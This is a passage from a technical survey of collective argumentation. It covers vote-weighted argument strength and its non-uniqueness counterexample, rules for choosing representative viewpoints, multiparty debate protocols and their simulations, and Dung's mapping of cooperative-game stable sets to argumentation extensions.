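If the attacks form no cycles, we can compute the strengths one at a time, starting from the unattacked arguments. Strengths in a cycle depend on one another, so we have to solve their equations together. If a and b attack each other and have supports 0.75 and 0.5, the only solution is 0.6 for a and 0.2 for b. These values satisfy both equations, since 0.75 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.6 and 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2.

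The constant ε matters when all the votes are positive. If a and b attack each other and both have full support, the equations only require their strengths to add up to 1, so there are infinitely many solutions. With ε = 0.1 and one vote for each argument, both supports fall to 0.909 and the only solution is a strength of 0.476 for each. The cycle A→B→C→A gives the same values. Dung's semantics leaves these three arguments undecided, and social argumentation gives each a strength of about one half, so the group still has no reason to prefer one of them.

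Leite and Martins proved that the solution is unique if, for every argument, the number of attackers times the support is less than 1. They conjectured that it is always unique under the product formula. In *On the Efficient Implementation of Social Abstract Argumentation* (2014), Correia, Cruz and Leite relied on this conjecture in designing an algorithm that updates one argument at a time, always using the latest values of the others. It handles cyclic debates with thousands of arguments in under a second, whereas the classical Newton-Raphson method often takes more than five minutes for 5,000 arguments.

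The conjecture turned out to be false. Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues (2017), in *A note on the uniqueness of models in social abstract argumentation*, proved that it holds for up to three arguments and found a counterexample with four. Leite, Correia and Cruz were among the authors. In the counterexample, a and c are each in mutual attack with both b and d. Every argument has one positive vote, and ε = 0.1. The equations have three solutions:

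| Strength of a and c | Strength of b and d |
|---|---|
| 0.366 | 0.366 |
| 0.889 | 0.011 |
| 0.011 | 0.889 |

The last two solutions correspond to the preferred extensions {a, c} and {b, d}, so there are again multiple answers, which Leite and Martins wanted to avoid. The algorithm stops at one solution without indicating that there are others, and the solution it reaches depends on the order in which it updates the arguments. If every argument starts at 0.5, updating them in alphabetical order makes b and d strong, while reverse alphabetical order makes a and c strong.

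Amgoud and colleagues consider dividing every support by the number of arguments in the debate, which makes the solution unique, and then multiplying the results back to restore the scale. But this makes the ranking of two arguments depend on unrelated ones. In their example with six arguments, a has a strength of 0.7074 and f has 0.7058. After 1,000 unconnected arguments are added, a has 0.9074 and f has 0.97, so f ranks above a.

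### What one vote can do

Eğilmez and colleagues extend the formula with votes on attacks. Each attack has its own support, and the attacker's strength is multiplied by this number before it reduces the target's strength. In their example, a debate about smoking, someone attacks the argument "governments should ban smoking" with "I like turtles". The turtle argument has 19 votes for and one against, because people like turtles. If only arguments receive votes, the attack reduces the strength of the argument for a ban from its support of 0.5 to 0.02. But the attack has four votes for and 36 against. When these votes count too, the argument for a ban has a strength of 0.35, close to the 0.39 it would have without the turtle argument.

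The turtle argument also shows that the formula gives little weight to turnout. Its 20 votes give it a support of 0.95, while an argument about addiction with 130 votes for and 61 against has only 0.68. With ε = 0.1, a single favourable vote gives a support of 0.91, so a new argument that only its author has voted for can start with more support than one that two thirds of a large audience voted for.

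The formula can also count one person's opinion twice. Suppose a has three votes for and one against, and its attacker b has one for and one against, so a has a strength of 0.375. A new voter opposes a because she finds b convincing. If she only votes against a, its strength falls to 0.3. If she only votes for b, it falls to 0.25. If she does both, it falls to 0.2, although she has only one reason. Votes on attacks allow her to register the same objection a third time. The two votes carry separate information if she has another reason for opposing a, but the totals do not show whether she does. Asking people to judge each argument apart from its attackers would help only if they complied.

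In *Collective Satisfaction Semantics for Opinion Based Argumentation* (2024), Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues object more broadly that reducing the votes on an argument to one number discards the information about who cast them. If four arguments each have the support of half the voters, the voters may form two camps that agree on nothing, or every voter may share some opinions with the others. A group needs to know which is the case if it wants to treat its worst-off members fairly.

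### Choosing viewpoints that represent the voters

Bernreiter and colleagues keep the individual ballots and leave Dung's semantics unchanged. They use the votes to choose a few preferred extensions, which they call points of view. Each preferred extension is consistent and contains a counterattack to every attack on it. The platform Polis instead groups voters with similar opinions by statistical clustering and picks comments to represent each group, but these comments may contradict one another, and the results are hard to explain.

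A ballot is any non-empty set of approved arguments. The method assumes that each voter would reach a consistent viewpoint if she had time to consider everything, and that her ballot roughly indicates that viewpoint. A viewpoint's representation score for a voter is the share of her approved arguments that it contains. For a Canadian voter who approves f2, p1 and p2, the score is 1/3 for {f1, f2, m1}, 2/3 for {p1, p2, p3, m1} and 1 for {f2, p1, p2, m1}. When the group selects several viewpoints, each voter's score is the highest she has for any of them.

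A voter's score cannot reach 1 if her approved arguments conflict or include one that no admissible set can defend. Core representation adjusts for this by dividing by the largest number of her approved arguments that any viewpoint contains. For a voter who approves f2, p1, p2 and p3, no viewpoint contains more than three of these arguments, so one that contains three scores 3/4 on the ordinary measure and 1 on the core measure. If there are as many viewpoints as voters, every voter can have a core score of 1.

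Representing everyone with only a few viewpoints is harder. Bernreiter and colleagues prove that deciding whether k viewpoints can give every voter an ordinary score of 1 is NP-complete. This holds even for one voter who approves one argument, because deciding whether an argument belongs to any preferred extension is already NP-complete. For core representation, the problem is harder still (complete for the class Θ₂P), because the algorithm must also find the best score that each voter could have. Both problems are manageable when the framework is small. Voters are also easier to represent in symmetric frameworks, where every attack is mutual. Every argument then attacks its own attackers, so a ballot without conflicts is admissible and some viewpoint contains all of it.

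### Four rules and what they guarantee

When a few viewpoints cannot satisfy everyone, the group needs a rule for choosing the best ones. Bernreiter and colleagues compare four:

- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the scores.
- The egalitarian rule maximises the lowest score.
- The harmonic rule sorts the scores from lowest to highest, multiplies them by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and maximises the sum.
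- MaxCov maximises the number of voters with a score of 1.

In their example, four voters have to choose one of three viewpoints:

| Viewpoint | Scores of the four voters | Sum | Harmonic sum | Lowest | Voters with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.08 | 0 | 3 |
| Second | 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1 | 2.9 | 1.23 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Third | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1.04 | 0.5 | 0 |

The utilitarian rule and MaxCov choose the first viewpoint, the harmonic rule the second and the egalitarian rule the third.

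For the Canadian data with two viewpoints, all four rules choose {p1, p2, p3, s1, s2}, which favours proportional representation with a single transferable vote. As the second viewpoint, the utilitarian rule and MaxCov choose {f2, p1, p2, m1}, and the other two rules choose {f1, f2, m1}. The first pair of viewpoints fully represents 159 of the 187 voters, and the second pair 154. However, the first pair gives a score of 0 to the three voters who approved only f1, while the second gives every voter at least 0.5. The average scores are 0.9378 for the first pair and 0.9360 for the second, a total difference of one third of a point across all voters. Including the small minority that rejects proportional representation therefore lowers the average score very little in this case.

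Averages can also leave out a large group. When k viewpoints are chosen for n voters, a group of at least n/k voters has a reasonable claim to one of the k places if a single viewpoint would give them all a score of 1. The strongest version of this requirement, strong justified representation, gives every member of such a group a score of 1 from the same chosen viewpoint. This is not always possible. Suppose there are four voters, two places and three possible viewpoints, and each viewpoint gives a score of 1 only to the first voter and a different one of the other three. Three pairs of voters then have a claim, but there are only two places.

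Justified representation requires less: only that at least one member of each such group have a score of 1. MaxCov always satisfies it. If its outcome gave no member of some such group a score of 1, at most n − n/k voters would have a score of 1, so one of the k viewpoints would be responsible for fewer than n/k of them. Replacing that viewpoint with the group's would increase the number of fully represented voters, which MaxCov has already maximised.

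The other three rules can fail this requirement. Suppose that two of four voters approve {a, b, c, d}, the third approves {e, f, g, h} and the fourth approves {e, i, j, k}. The available viewpoints are {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e, f, g, h} and {a, b, c, e, i, j, k}. All three rules choose the last two, so the first two voters, who are half the electorate, miss d and score 3/4. MaxCov would give those two voters a full score and leave one of the others with 1/4. Whether that is fairer is debatable, since justified representation does not depend on how badly the remaining voters fare.

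### Tests on simulated debates

Bernreiter and colleagues had no collection of real debates with both votes and attacks, so they generated synthetic ones. They used 50 random frameworks with ten preferred extensions each. From each framework, they picked five extensions at random as the true viewpoints of five parties and drew 20 ballots around each viewpoint. A dispersion parameter between 0 and 1 set the amount of noise. At 0, voters approved only arguments from their party's viewpoint, and at 1, every ballot was equally likely. They tested 11 noise levels on each framework, with five repetitions per level, for a total of 2,750 cases.

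Choosing three or four viewpoints for the five parties reduced the scores only slightly, and choosing more than five raised them little. With three viewpoints, every rule did better than a random choice, although random choices also scored fairly high on average. The harmonic rule protected the worst-off voter almost as well as the egalitarian rule. MaxCov served the worst-off voter poorly, and its average score fell sharply as noise increased because few noisy ballots fit any viewpoint completely. Bernreiter and colleagues recommend the utilitarian rule in general, the harmonic rule as a fairer alternative, and MaxCov when justified representation is essential.

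The exact rules quickly become slow as the number of preferred extensions grows. The utilitarian rule took 5.63 seconds on average for frameworks with 18 to 22 preferred extensions, and with 23 to 27 it finished only one of 30 cases within the 45-second limit. A greedy version, which adds one viewpoint at a time, solved all the cases with 28 to 32 extensions in 0.12 seconds on average. With three viewpoints, the greedy versions achieved at least 96% of the best possible result on average at every level of noise, except for the egalitarian version, which fell to 89%. With five viewpoints, the egalitarian version fell to 74%.

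Each simulated voter starts from a preferred extension and adds noise, which is the same assumption that underlies the representation score. The simulations therefore show how well the rules work if voters behave this way, but do not test whether they do. The 21 Canadian voters whose ballots fit no viewpoint may have made mistakes, or they may hold considered opinions that the framework rules out.

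### Votes against arguments

An approval ballot does not distinguish between an argument that a voter opposes and one that she never read. If she approves a, opposes b and never read c, the viewpoints {a, b} and {a, c} both score 1. Rossie and colleagues therefore let voters give each argument 1 for acceptance, −1 for rejection or 0 for abstention. They assume that all voters know the whole framework, and they require only that nobody accept two arguments if one attacks the other. Some of the Canadian ballots break this rule.

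Their collective satisfaction semantics compares each ballot with each extension. An extension counts as a ballot with 1 for its members and −1 for everything else. Satisfaction is the number of arguments on which the voter and the extension agree, dissatisfaction is minus the number on which they hold opposite views, and utility is the sum of the two. The group chooses the extension with the best total, the best minimum or the best leximin, which compares the lowest values first and then the next lowest. In the paper's main example, six voters judge five arguments:

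| Voter | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The framework has five preferred extensions:

| Extension | Total utility | Lowest utility | Lowest satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| {b, c} | −1 | −2 | 1 |
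| {c, d} | −9 | −3 | 0 |
| {a, e} | 11 | −1 | 1 |
| {c, e} | 5 | −2 | 1 |

Total utility and lowest utility both select {a, e}. Lowest satisfaction leaves a three-way tie, which leximin resolves in favour of {a, e}. The rules of Bernreiter and colleagues also choose {a, e} if they use only the positive votes. The three labelling operators of Caminada and Pigozzi accept nothing, because each argument except c has at least one voter against it, and the operators cannot justify accepting c alone.

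Rossie and colleagues also test a method that combines the vote scores of Leite and Martins with a rule that deletes any attack from a lower-scoring argument on a higher-scoring one. The method selects {c, e}. Argument a scores 0.82 because five of the six voters accept it and one rejects it. Argument c scores 0.91 because one voter accepts it and the rest abstain, so c defeats a. Deleting attacks can also lead the group to accept two arguments that conflict in the original framework.

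They then compare the methods on ten properties, six of which they consider essential. By their account, every method satisfies four of the ten:

- The order of the voters does not matter (essential).
- The names of the arguments do not matter (essential).
- A ballot that matches a winning extension never makes it lose (essential).
- If two groups of voters choose the same extension, so do the two groups together.

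The table gives their results for the other six. The first three rows list essential properties. "Mostly" means that the method satisfies the property under the preferred and stable semantics but not under the complete semantics.

| Property | Labelling operators | Utilitarian, harmonic | Egalitarian | MaxCov | Deleting attacks | Satisfaction, total | Satisfaction, minimum or leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
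| The group accepts something if every extension is non-empty | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| If all voters submit the same extension, it wins | yes | mostly | mostly | mostly | yes | yes | yes |
| No accepted argument attacks another | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The group accepts an argument that everyone accepts | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| If a majority submits the same extension, it wins | no | no | no | mostly | no | yes | no |
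| Enough extra votes for an extension make it win | no | mostly | no | mostly | yes | yes | no |

One result said to hold for all the methods is false for the method that deletes attacks. Suppose a and b attack each other. In one group, a has one vote for it and none against, and b has eight for and one against. The scores are 0.91 and 0.88, so a wins. In another group, a has two votes for and eight against, and b has none for and one against, so a wins again. When the groups are combined, a has three for and eight against, while b has eight for and two against, and b wins easily. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, can occur because a ratio of votes ignores how many people voted.

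The approval rules fail under the complete semantics because one complete extension can contain another. If {a} and {a, d} are both complete, a ballot approving only a gives each extension a score of 1. Satisfaction avoids the tie because it counts d against the larger extension when the voter has rejected d.

Rossie and colleagues conclude that their semantics does better than the existing approaches. The table supports this for groups that use the complete semantics. Under the other two semantics, the approval rules also satisfy every essential property, and MaxCov satisfies the same properties as total satisfaction. The main advantage of the new method there is that it counts votes against an argument. The method treats every argument outside an extension as rejected, even if it is only undecided, so a voter who firmly rejects an argument counts as satisfied when the group is undecided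 about it.

Rossie and colleagues' method chooses a single extension, which a group needs when it has to make a decision. Bernreiter and colleagues' method can choose several, which gives an organiser or a politician a summary of what the participants think.

### Coherence without consistency

*Combining Social Choice Theory and Argumentation* (Ganzer-Ripoll, Criado and colleagues, 2018) models a group deciding on a single proposal, as on the participation websites of Barcelona and Reykjavík. Participants put forward arguments that attack or defend the proposal or other arguments, and then label any of them *in*, *out* or *undecided*. Their labels need not be rational, since people often contradict themselves. Only the group's labelling must be what the paper calls coherent. Roughly, an accepted argument must have more in its favour than against it, and the reverse holds for a rejected argument.

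Two of the aggregation functions guarantee a coherent result even if none of the individual labellings is coherent. They consider votes on related arguments as well as on the argument itself, so they give up independence, the condition that caused the impossibility results for pooling verdicts. However, their results meet a weaker standard than Dung's. A proposal with two accepted arguments in its favour and one accepted objection can pass, although nobody has answered the objection. People often make decisions this way, adopting a plan whose drawbacks they acknowledge. But the resulting position cannot withstand every attack, and because arguments are counted, a side can gain by splitting one reason into several.

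Polls can also ask voters to explain their opinions. Rago and Toni's *Quantitative Argumentation Debates with Votes for Opinion Polling* (2017) describes a poll in which voters can add statements that justify their opinions and make them rational. This produces better votes but takes more effort, and the Canadian participants who approved one comment and left might not have taken part in such a poll.

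In *A Voting Argumentation Framework* (Karanikolas, Bisquert and Kaklamanis, 2019), voters rank the alternatives, and each preference becomes an argument that others can attack. The stronger the attacks on a preference, the less it counts when the group applies a voting rule. The method is meant to limit the influence of false or unjustified preferences, such as fake product reviews. However, the number of attacks on a preference depends partly on how many people dislike it, so a minority with unpopular preferences could have its votes count for less as well as being outvoted.

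Agents who accept the same arguments and attacks may still differ in how cautious they are. *Disagree and Commit* (2025) studies agents who share a framework but use different semantics. It measures how similar their extensions can be on the topic arguments they want to agree about, comparing the extensions that match best. In the Nixon diamond, for example, a cautious agent using the grounded semantics accepts neither argument, while a bolder one using the preferred semantics accepts one of the two, so they can never fully agree. Further votes on the arguments would not remove this difference, because it comes from the standard of acceptance each agent applies.

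## Debate protocols for more than two agents

Merging and voting methods apply a formula to opinions that the agents have already formed. The fourth approach has the agents argue with one another, on the view that a group's result should come from an exchange of arguments. Bonzon and Maudet (2011), in *On the Outcomes of Multiparty Persuasion*, had in mind online platforms where users change a shared debate whenever they like and nobody collects their full opinions. A debate can also require fewer judgments from each agent. To merge frameworks with 20 arguments, each agent would have to judge 380 ordered pairs, but in a debate she judges only the attacks that come up.

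In a two-player dispute game, the players take turns, each move attacks the one before, and the game ends when a player has no move. With more than two agents, a protocol must determine who speaks next and whether a speaker has to answer the latest move or can return to an earlier one. The debate no longer ends when one agent has no move, because another may still have one. Agents on the same side may also contradict one another, since they can reject the same argument for incompatible reasons.

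### A debate about one argument

In Bonzon and Maudet's protocol, all the agents know the same arguments and use the grounded semantics, but each has her own private attack relation. They debate a single argument, called the issue. Agents whose grounded extension contains the issue form the camp for it, and the others form the camp against it. The agents tell a central authority only which camp they belong to.

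The debate takes place on a common board that at first contains only the issue, so the camp against it moves first. An agent can either assert an attack that she holds against an argument already on the board or contradict an attack on the board that she does not hold. Asserting an attack also adds the attacking argument to the board if it is new. An attack counts as long as more agents have asserted it than contradicted it.

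Every move must change the status of the issue. An agent against the issue must remove it from the board's grounded extension, and an agent for it must put it back. A move can concern any argument on the board, so it need not answer the previous move. The camps take turns, but the members of a camp do not coordinate, and the authority accepts the first suitable move that any of them proposes. The debate ends when a camp has no move left on its turn. It must end because there are finitely many attacks and no agent may make the same move twice.

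Bonzon and Maudet give an example with three agents and the issue c:

- Agent 1 holds a→b and a→c. She accepts only a.
- Agent 2 holds a→b and b→c. She accepts a and c.
- Agent 3 holds b→c. She accepts a and b.

Agents 1 and 3 are therefore against c, and agent 2 is for it. The debate can run as follows:

| Turn | Move | Attacks that count | Status of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 asserts a→c | a→c | rejected |
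| 2 | Agent 2 contradicts a→c | none | accepted |
| 3 | Agent 3 asserts b→c | b→c | rejected |
| 4 | Agent 2 asserts a→b | a→b, b→c | accepted |
| 5 | Agent 3 contradicts a→b | b→c | rejected |

Agent 2 cannot contradict b→c because she holds it herself, and she has already asserted a→b. She has no other move, so the group rejects c.

### When the debate matches the majority

A majority vote on each attack would keep a→b and b→c, so the group would accept c. No order of moves in the debate can reach this result. Agent 1 could bring it about, since she holds a→b and does not hold b→c. But either vote would help the camp for c, and every move must serve the speaker's own camp, so she can cast neither.

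The debate gives the same result as a majority vote here, because two of the three agents reject c. But the larger side does not always win. Suppose agent 1 holds only b→c, agent 3 holds only a→c, and agent 2 holds no attacks. Agents 1 and 3 both reject c, but neither holds the other's attack. Agent 2 contradicts each attack as it appears and wins against both.

Bonzon and Maudet explain such results in terms of what each camp can enforce. A camp has constructive control of an attack if its members who hold the attack outnumber the members of the other camp who deny it. It has destructive control if at least as many of its members deny the attack as members of the other camp hold it. In the first example, the camp against c has both kinds of control over a→b. Agent 1 could establish the attack because agent 2 would not contradict it, and agent 3 can cancel agent 2's vote for it. Only cancelling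 that vote helps the camp, so only agent 3 votes.

Bonzon and Maudet prove that if no camp has both kinds of control over any attack, at least one order of moves gives the same verdict on the issue as majority merging. Under this condition, for each attack, either both camps have constructive control or both have destructive control. If both have constructive control, more agents in total hold the attack than deny it, so the majority keeps it. If both have destructive control, at least as many agents deny the attack as hold it, so the majority drops it. Neither camp can therefore enforce a decision about an attack that differs from the majority's.

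Other orders of moves may still give a different verdict. *Collective argumentation* at one point lists convergence to the merged result as a guarantee of the protocol, but the debate about c above is a counterexample.

### How the order of moves decides the winner

Bonzon and Maudet also give an example with five agents in which either camp can win. Three agents are enough to show the effect. Again the issue is c:

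- Agent 1 holds a→b and d→c, and is against c.
- Agent 2 holds b→c, and is against c.
- Agent 3 holds a→b, b→c and b→d, and is for c.

Suppose agent 2 opens with b→c. Agent 3 replies with a→b, agent 2 contradicts that move, and agent 3 has no move left, so the group rejects c.

Now suppose agent 1 opens with d→c. Agent 3 replies with b→d, and agent 1 answers with a→b, which defeats b and so restores d. Agent 3 then contradicts d→c. Agent 2 would like to play b→c, but this would no longer change the status of c, because a now defeats b. Contradicting a→b would not change it either, because b→c has not been played. The two moves together would defeat c, but the protocol allows only one move at a time, and each must change the status of c. The group therefore accepts c, which is also the result of a majority vote on attacks.

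Bonzon and Maudet call an attack such as a→b a switch. In the first debate, it defends c. In the second, an opponent of c uses it as an attack, and it then blocks her own camp's best argument. Agents 1 and 2 want the same verdict, but without coordination one can undermine the other's case. The outcome depends on which of them the authority hears first, even though nobody's opinion changes.

Letting agents add votes to an attack that already counts does not solve this problem. Bonzon and Maudet prove that a camp gains nothing from such reinforcement under their protocol and may lose by it. In their example, a camp defends the issue a against b by asserting c→b, and a second member reinforces the assertion. Later the opponents attack a with a new argument, e, and b becomes the camp's only defence because it attacks e. The camp now needs to remove c→b, but its own extra vote has made that impossible.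 They conclude that uncoordinated agents do better to wait and make only moves with an immediate effect.

### The smallest change that flips an issue

Agents could argue more effectively if they knew which attacks matter. Kontarinis, Bonzon and colleagues study target sets in *Rewriting Rules for the Computation of Goal-Oriented Changes in an Argumentation System*. A target set is a set of attacks to add or remove that achieves a goal, such as getting an argument accepted, with no unnecessary changes.

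In their example, a and b attack each other, and c and e both attack the issue d. The agents have settled the conflict between a and b. They still dispute the two attacks on d, which are on the board, and the attacks a→c and b→c, which are not. The target sets depend on what counts as acceptance:

| Goal | Target sets |
|---|---|
| d is in some preferred extension | Remove e→d, and either remove c→d, add a→c or add b→c |
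| d is in every preferred extension | Remove e→d, and either remove c→d or add both a→c and b→c |
| d is in the grounded extension | Remove e→d and c→d |

If only a→c is added, d is defended in the extension that contains a but not in the one that contains b. Adding b→c as well defends d in both. The grounded extension contains neither a nor b, so neither can defend d there.

Kontarinis and colleagues wrote a program that works backwards from a goal to the changes that would achieve it. It finds every target set for getting an argument into the grounded extension, but it also returns some changes that fail. When the goal is to get an argument out of the grounded extension, every change it returns works.

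A camp can sometimes win only by voting on attacks outside its target sets, though staying within them seems the obvious strategy. Kontarinis, Bonzon and colleagues, in *Empirical Evaluation of Strategies for Multiparty Argumentative Debates*, give an example with two agents for an argument c and two against. If both camps stick to target sets, the supporters lose. They can win if one of them adds an attack on c, d→c, which is harmless at first because b attacks d. An opponent defends d by asserting a→b. The supporters then remove d→c, and the opponents' main attack, b→c, fails because a defeats b.

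### Testing strategies in simulated debates

The same paper compares strategies by simulation. Ten agents debate 20 arguments, and each of ten disputed attacks has a 50% chance of belonging to any given agent's framework. The agents take turns in a fixed order, and the debate ends when all ten pass in a row. They vote for or against attacks, at most once each, and a vote counts for more if the agent is an expert on the topics involved. An agent who is losing follows one of these strategies:

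1. Vote only if the vote changes the status of the issue by itself, as in Bonzon and Maudet's protocol.
2. Vote only if the vote adds or removes an attack in a target set.
3. Vote on any attack in a target set, even if the vote does not yet tip the balance.
4. Follow the third strategy when losing, and when winning, reinforce the attacks that the other camp needs to change.

Under the first three strategies, an agent passes when it is winning. Kontarinis and colleagues left out debates in which one camp had eight or more members, because the larger camp nearly always won. They ran every combination of strategies ten times on each of the remaining 50 sets of agents, for a total of 40,500 debates.

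When both camps used the third or fourth strategy, 88% of the debates reached the same verdict as merging, which here meant a vote by all ten agents on every disputed attack. The figure fell to 66% when the supporters used the first strategy and the opponents the fourth. The supporters won 38% of debates in that case, and 75% when the strategies were swapped.

The advantage of reinforcement is compatible with Bonzon and Maudet's advice to wait, because a single vote can always be decisive in their protocol, whereas here an attack may need two or three. An agent who votes only when her vote is decisive can then block her own side, because no member is willing to cast the first vote.

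Debates matched the verdict from merging most often, 97.6% of the time, when both camps voted at random whenever they were losing. This is because the agents cast many more votes, and the debates often lasted around 250 rounds instead of 25. The agents' private frameworks never change in these protocols, so a debate is in effect a vote on attacks in which the participants choose what to vote on. The longer it continues, the closer it comes to a full vote.

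These percentages come from agents who adopt each disputed attack with probability 1/2. Members of a real camp probably share some of their reasons, so they would have fewer chances to undermine one another.

### Calling in an expert

A debate may end with a result that one more vote would overturn. *Collective argumentation* describes a procedure by Kontarinis and colleagues for deciding whether to consult another expert and whom to choose. Each argument has a list of topics. A vote on an attack counts two points for each topic in the voter's expertise that both arguments share, and one point for each that only one argument has. An attack is weak if a single expert could reverse the group's decision about it. An argument's status is persistent if it stays the same however the weak attacks turn out.

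The group does not know in advance how a new expert will vote, so it has to compare the results that each candidate could produce. It can choose, for instance, the candidate with the best possible result or the one whose worst possible result is least bad. The most qualified candidate is not always the best choice, because her additional knowledge can overturn a result that would otherwise have been safe. Suppose two arguments both concern health, one of them also concerns cost, and the attack between them leads by three points. An expert on health alone can reduce the lead to one, but an expert on both topics can reduce it to zero, which removes the attack. The procedure also assumes that the first experts do not change their minds, although Polacsek and Cholvy point out that experts sometimes do.

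### Debates with degrees of acceptance

The protocols above have two camps because an argument is either in the grounded extension or not. Kontarinis and colleagues also consider debates in which arguments can support as well as attack one another and the issue has a value between −1 and 1. The board keeps the attacks and supports that more agents favour than oppose. Each group has a target value for the issue, and a move is relevant if it brings the issue closer to that target. The debate ends when nobody has a relevant move.

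Groups whose target value lies between the extremes can change sides during a debate. For example, a group that wants a value of 0.2 will support the issue when its value is −0.5 and oppose it when its value is 0.9. *Regulating Multiparty Persuasion with Bipolar Arguments* points out that relevance can be defined in several ways in this setting, each of which leads to a different protocol.

### Exchanges without a winner

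Agents in a group sometimes want to learn from one another without settling an issue. In Bromuri and Morge's *Multiparty Argumentation Game for Consensual Expansion*, the agents may start with different arguments. They first play an argument game, in which they put all their arguments on a common board. When everyone has withdrawn, they play an attack game, in which they assert the attacks they hold and deny the ones they reject. An agent can deny an attack only if she knows both arguments. The board records an attack as disputed if anyone denies it and as agreed otherwise.

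Each agent then uses the board to expand her own framework, and Bromuri and Morge prove that the result is the consensual expansion of Coste-Marquis and colleagues. No agent has to know all the frameworks, because the board contains all the information they need. Their example uses the four agents whose frameworks showed how the sum and the maximum can select different results. The game ends with b→c and c→d agreed, and a→b, b→a, a→d and b→d disputed.

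The game works only if the agents are honest, but they lose less by being honest here than in a debate with two camps, since there is no issue to win. The board also records who denied whose attack, but it does not record every disagreement. For example, it omits the disagreement between agents 1 and 4 about a→b, because agent 4 has already denied the same attack to agent 3 and cannot deny it twice.

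Torroni and Gabbriellini, in *Capturing Bottom-Up Argumentation*, object to any control of online debates and want participants to organise themselves. They would use argumentation semantics to rank arguments, as a search engine ranks pages, instead of accepting some and rejecting others. In their microdebates on Twitter, users tag the opinions they support and the ones they oppose. A message that contains both kinds of tag creates an attack, and each further message with the same attack adds one to its weight. The system is easy to join, but it rewards repetition, which Bonzon and Maudet's protocol forbids.

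### Agents who change their minds

*Collective argumentation* describes a model by Ontañón and Plaza in which agents predict the outcome of a new case from past cases they know. They challenge one another's predictions with counterexamples, add what they learn to their knowledge and revise their predictions. They vote only if they run out of counterexamples before they all agree.

Dupuis de Tarlé, Bonzon and Maudet (2022), in *Multiagent Dynamics of Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, simulate debates in which agents learn arguments from one another. All agents agree on which arguments attack which, but each knows only some of the arguments. They evaluate arguments by the formula

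strength(a) = 1 / (1 + the sum of the strengths of a's attackers).

An argument without attackers has a strength of 1. A single attacker of strength 1 reduces an argument's strength to 0.5. If another argument of strength 1 attacks that attacker, the original argument's strength rises to 0.67.

An agent's opinion is the strength of the issue according to the arguments she knows, and she is comfortable if the issue's strength on the board is close enough to her opinion. An uncomfortable agent may add an argument that brings the board closer to her opinion. A comfortable agent may add arguments as long as they do not make her uncomfortable. All agents move at the same time, and after each round each agent may learn the new arguments. To represent confirmation bias, the model makes an agent less likely to learn an argument that has moved the board away from her opinion.

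Suppose agent 1 knows only that x attacks the issue, while agent 2 also knows that y attacks x. Agent 1's opinion of the issue is 0.5 and agent 2's is 0.67. Once x and y are both on the board, the issue's value is 0.67. If agent 1 learns y, the two agents agree. If she does not, she keeps her opinion of 0.5, and they still disagree after a debate in which both arguments appeared.

For each hypothesis, Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues ran 1,000 debates with seven agents and 20 arguments. They then repeated the experiment with a version in which agents also vote for arguments they know and against those they do not, which changes the arguments' weights. The table shows the correlations they found:

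| Relationship | Without votes | With votes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of learning and spread of final opinions | −0.67 | −0.62 |
| Probability of learning and average dissatisfaction | −0.70 | −0.53 |
| Probability of learning and distance of the result from the merged value | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| Size of the comfort zone and number of comfortable agents | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Number of agents with identical initial knowledge and their dissatisfaction | −0.29 | −0.24 |

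Agents who learn more readily end up closer together and more satisfied. This is partly built into the model, because agents who learn everything on the board share more of their arguments. The simulations provide less evidence about polarisation because they do not show what happens when confirmation bias grows stronger. The probability of learning an unwelcome argument was always 0.1 below that of learning a welcome one, with a minimum of zero.

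Large groups of like-minded agents had only a small advantage. Without votes, the board does not record how many agents support an argument, so ten agents who know the same few arguments can contribute no more than one, and a single better-informed opponent can outargue them. Voting did not increase the group's advantage, but it almost eliminated the link between learning and the merged result. Dupuis de Tarlé and colleagues suggest that this is because voting gives weights to the arguments on the board, while those in the merged framework remain unweighted.

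In the model, chance determines which arguments an agent learns, but on a real platform this also depends on what she reads first and when she stops. Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues (2024) study how the order in which readers consider arguments affects which of the central ones they find acceptable on the debate platform Kialo, where an average user is unlikely to have time to read every argument.

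## Frameworks that represent the agents themselves

The fifth approach to collective argumentation adds the agents to the framework, so the verdict can depend on who holds each argument and who may defend it. In a debate protocol, by contrast, the common board shows which arguments the agents have put forward, but the rules for accepting them don't depend on who put them forward.

### Payoffs as arguments

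Dung's 1995 paper already applied argumentation to groups of people, through John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of cooperative games. In these games, players form coalitions and divide what they win. A function V gives the amount that each coalition can secure by acting as a team. An imputation lists a payoff for each player. An imputation p dominates another, q, if there is a coalition K whose members all get more in p than in q, and whose payoffs in p total no more than V(K). The members of K then have a reason to reject q, because they can secure their payoffs in p by acting together.

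Dung treats imputations as arguments and domination as attack. In his example with three players, any two of them or all three can win 2 units together, and a player alone wins nothing. If the players consider the payoffs (0.8, 0.6, 0.6), players 1 and 2 could leave and take 1 unit each, so (1, 1, 0) attacks this division.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution to a game, now called a stable set, is a set of imputations that do not dominate one another and that together dominate every imputation outside the set. This is the definition of a stable extension, applied to payoffs. For example, in one game where three players divide 2 units, the set containing (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) is stable. Switching between any two of these divisions benefits only one player, and a player alone can secure nothing. In every other division, at least two players get less than 1, so both would gain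 from the division in the set that gives each of them 1. The game has infinitely many other stable sets, including some in which two players fix the third's share below 2/3 and keep the rest.

The core is the set of imputations that no other imputation dominates. It corresponds to the arguments without attackers, which are the first to enter the grounded extension. In this game the core is empty. An imputation could belong to it only if every pair of players got at least 2 units between them. The totals of the three pairs would then add up to at least 6, but they always add up to 4, because each player belongs to two pairs. The grounded extension is therefore empty too, and a sceptical reasoner endorses no division.

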